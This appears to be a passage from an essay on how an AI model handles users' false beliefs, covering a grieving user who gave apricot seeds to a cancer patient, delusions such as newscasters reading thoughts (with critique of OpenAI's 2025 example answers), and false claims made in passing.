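Describing the amygdalin trials immediately would be cruel and would protect nobody. The assistant can talk about the loss first, and can truthfully say that the user was trying to help. It can't answer "Yes, they did," because that would be a white lie and might lead the user to recommend the seeds to somebody else.

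Waiting is acceptable here because nobody is about to act on the false belief. If the mother were alive and still had the seeds, the assistant would have to warn the user immediately, however upset the user was. And if the grieving user asks directly whether the seeds did harm, putting off the answer would be evasive. The assistant could truthfully say that the seeds don't treat cancer and can cause cyanide poisoning, that it can't tell whether they affected the mother, and that her doctors may be able to.

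### Delusional beliefs

A delusion is a belief firmly held despite clear evidence against it, usually as part of a mental illness. Clinicians generally advise against arguing with a delusion or pretending to share it. Arguing rarely works, and it can damage the trust that might later help get the person into treatment. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist asks how the person came to the belief and helps them consider other explanations.

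The break-even formula gives a similar answer. If direct confrontation lowers belief by only 1 point in most people but raises it by 10 points in the rest, and saying nothing has no effect, confrontation does worse than silence once the second group exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, of people. Delusions are therefore the strongest case for holding back, but they are a poor model for ordinary misbeliefs, which do respond to evidence.

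OpenAI's 2025 rule was to affirm the person's emotional experience without affirming or escalating the ungrounded belief. In its example, a user says that newscasters on television can read their thoughts. In the approved answer, the assistant acknowledges that the user seems to have noticed a strong link, says that minds can find patterns in what "might just be coincidences", and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related. This resembles what a therapist would do, but the assistant never states that newscasters can't read minds. By the standard applied to apricot seeds, its "might" is a softened verdict.

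When the same user sounds stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI instead wants the model to express sympathy, mention that stress can cause such experiences, and suggest talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. The suggested wording includes "I can't tell you why the newscasters would be singling you out", which a frightened person could take as confirmation that the newscasters are doing so. "I don't believe the newscasters can see your thoughts, but I can tell how frightening this is" would be just as gentle and harder to misread. The assistant can say this once and then stop arguing, because the aim is to get the person help.

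An assistant has less information than a therapist. It can't examine anyone, may have only a few lines of text, and may not be able to follow up the next week, so it may fail to tell an unusual opinion from an illness. That is a reason to keep questions open and point towards people who can help, but not to agree, since confirming a persecution story can lead someone to confront a neighbour or stop taking medication.

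### A claim nobody asked about

People often mention a false belief while asking for something else. An assistant that corrected every one would be tiresome, and leaving some uncorrected is harmless. If someone wants help with a eulogy for a grandmother who always said that going out with wet hair gives you a cold, the assistant can let the belief pass, as long as it doesn't add its own claim that she was right.

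The apricot user didn't ask whether the seeds work either, but the request for a shop makes sense only if they do. An answer that gave the address without mentioning the cyanide would withhold information that OpenAI's rule on omissions covers. The more the request depends on the false claim, and the more harm acting on it could cause, the stronger the reason to speak up without being asked.

Many requests fall in between. A novelist may want a scene in which a village healer cures a tumour with apricot seeds, and the assistant can write it because readers don't take a character's words as the assistant's own advice. A user who wants a leaflet recommending the seeds translated for a patient group is different, because real patients will read it. The assistant could translate the text faithfully and tell the user in a separate note that the central claim is false and the seeds are poisonous,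 or it could decline. Correcting the leaflet without telling the user would be deceptive, and making it more persuasive would help to endorse it.
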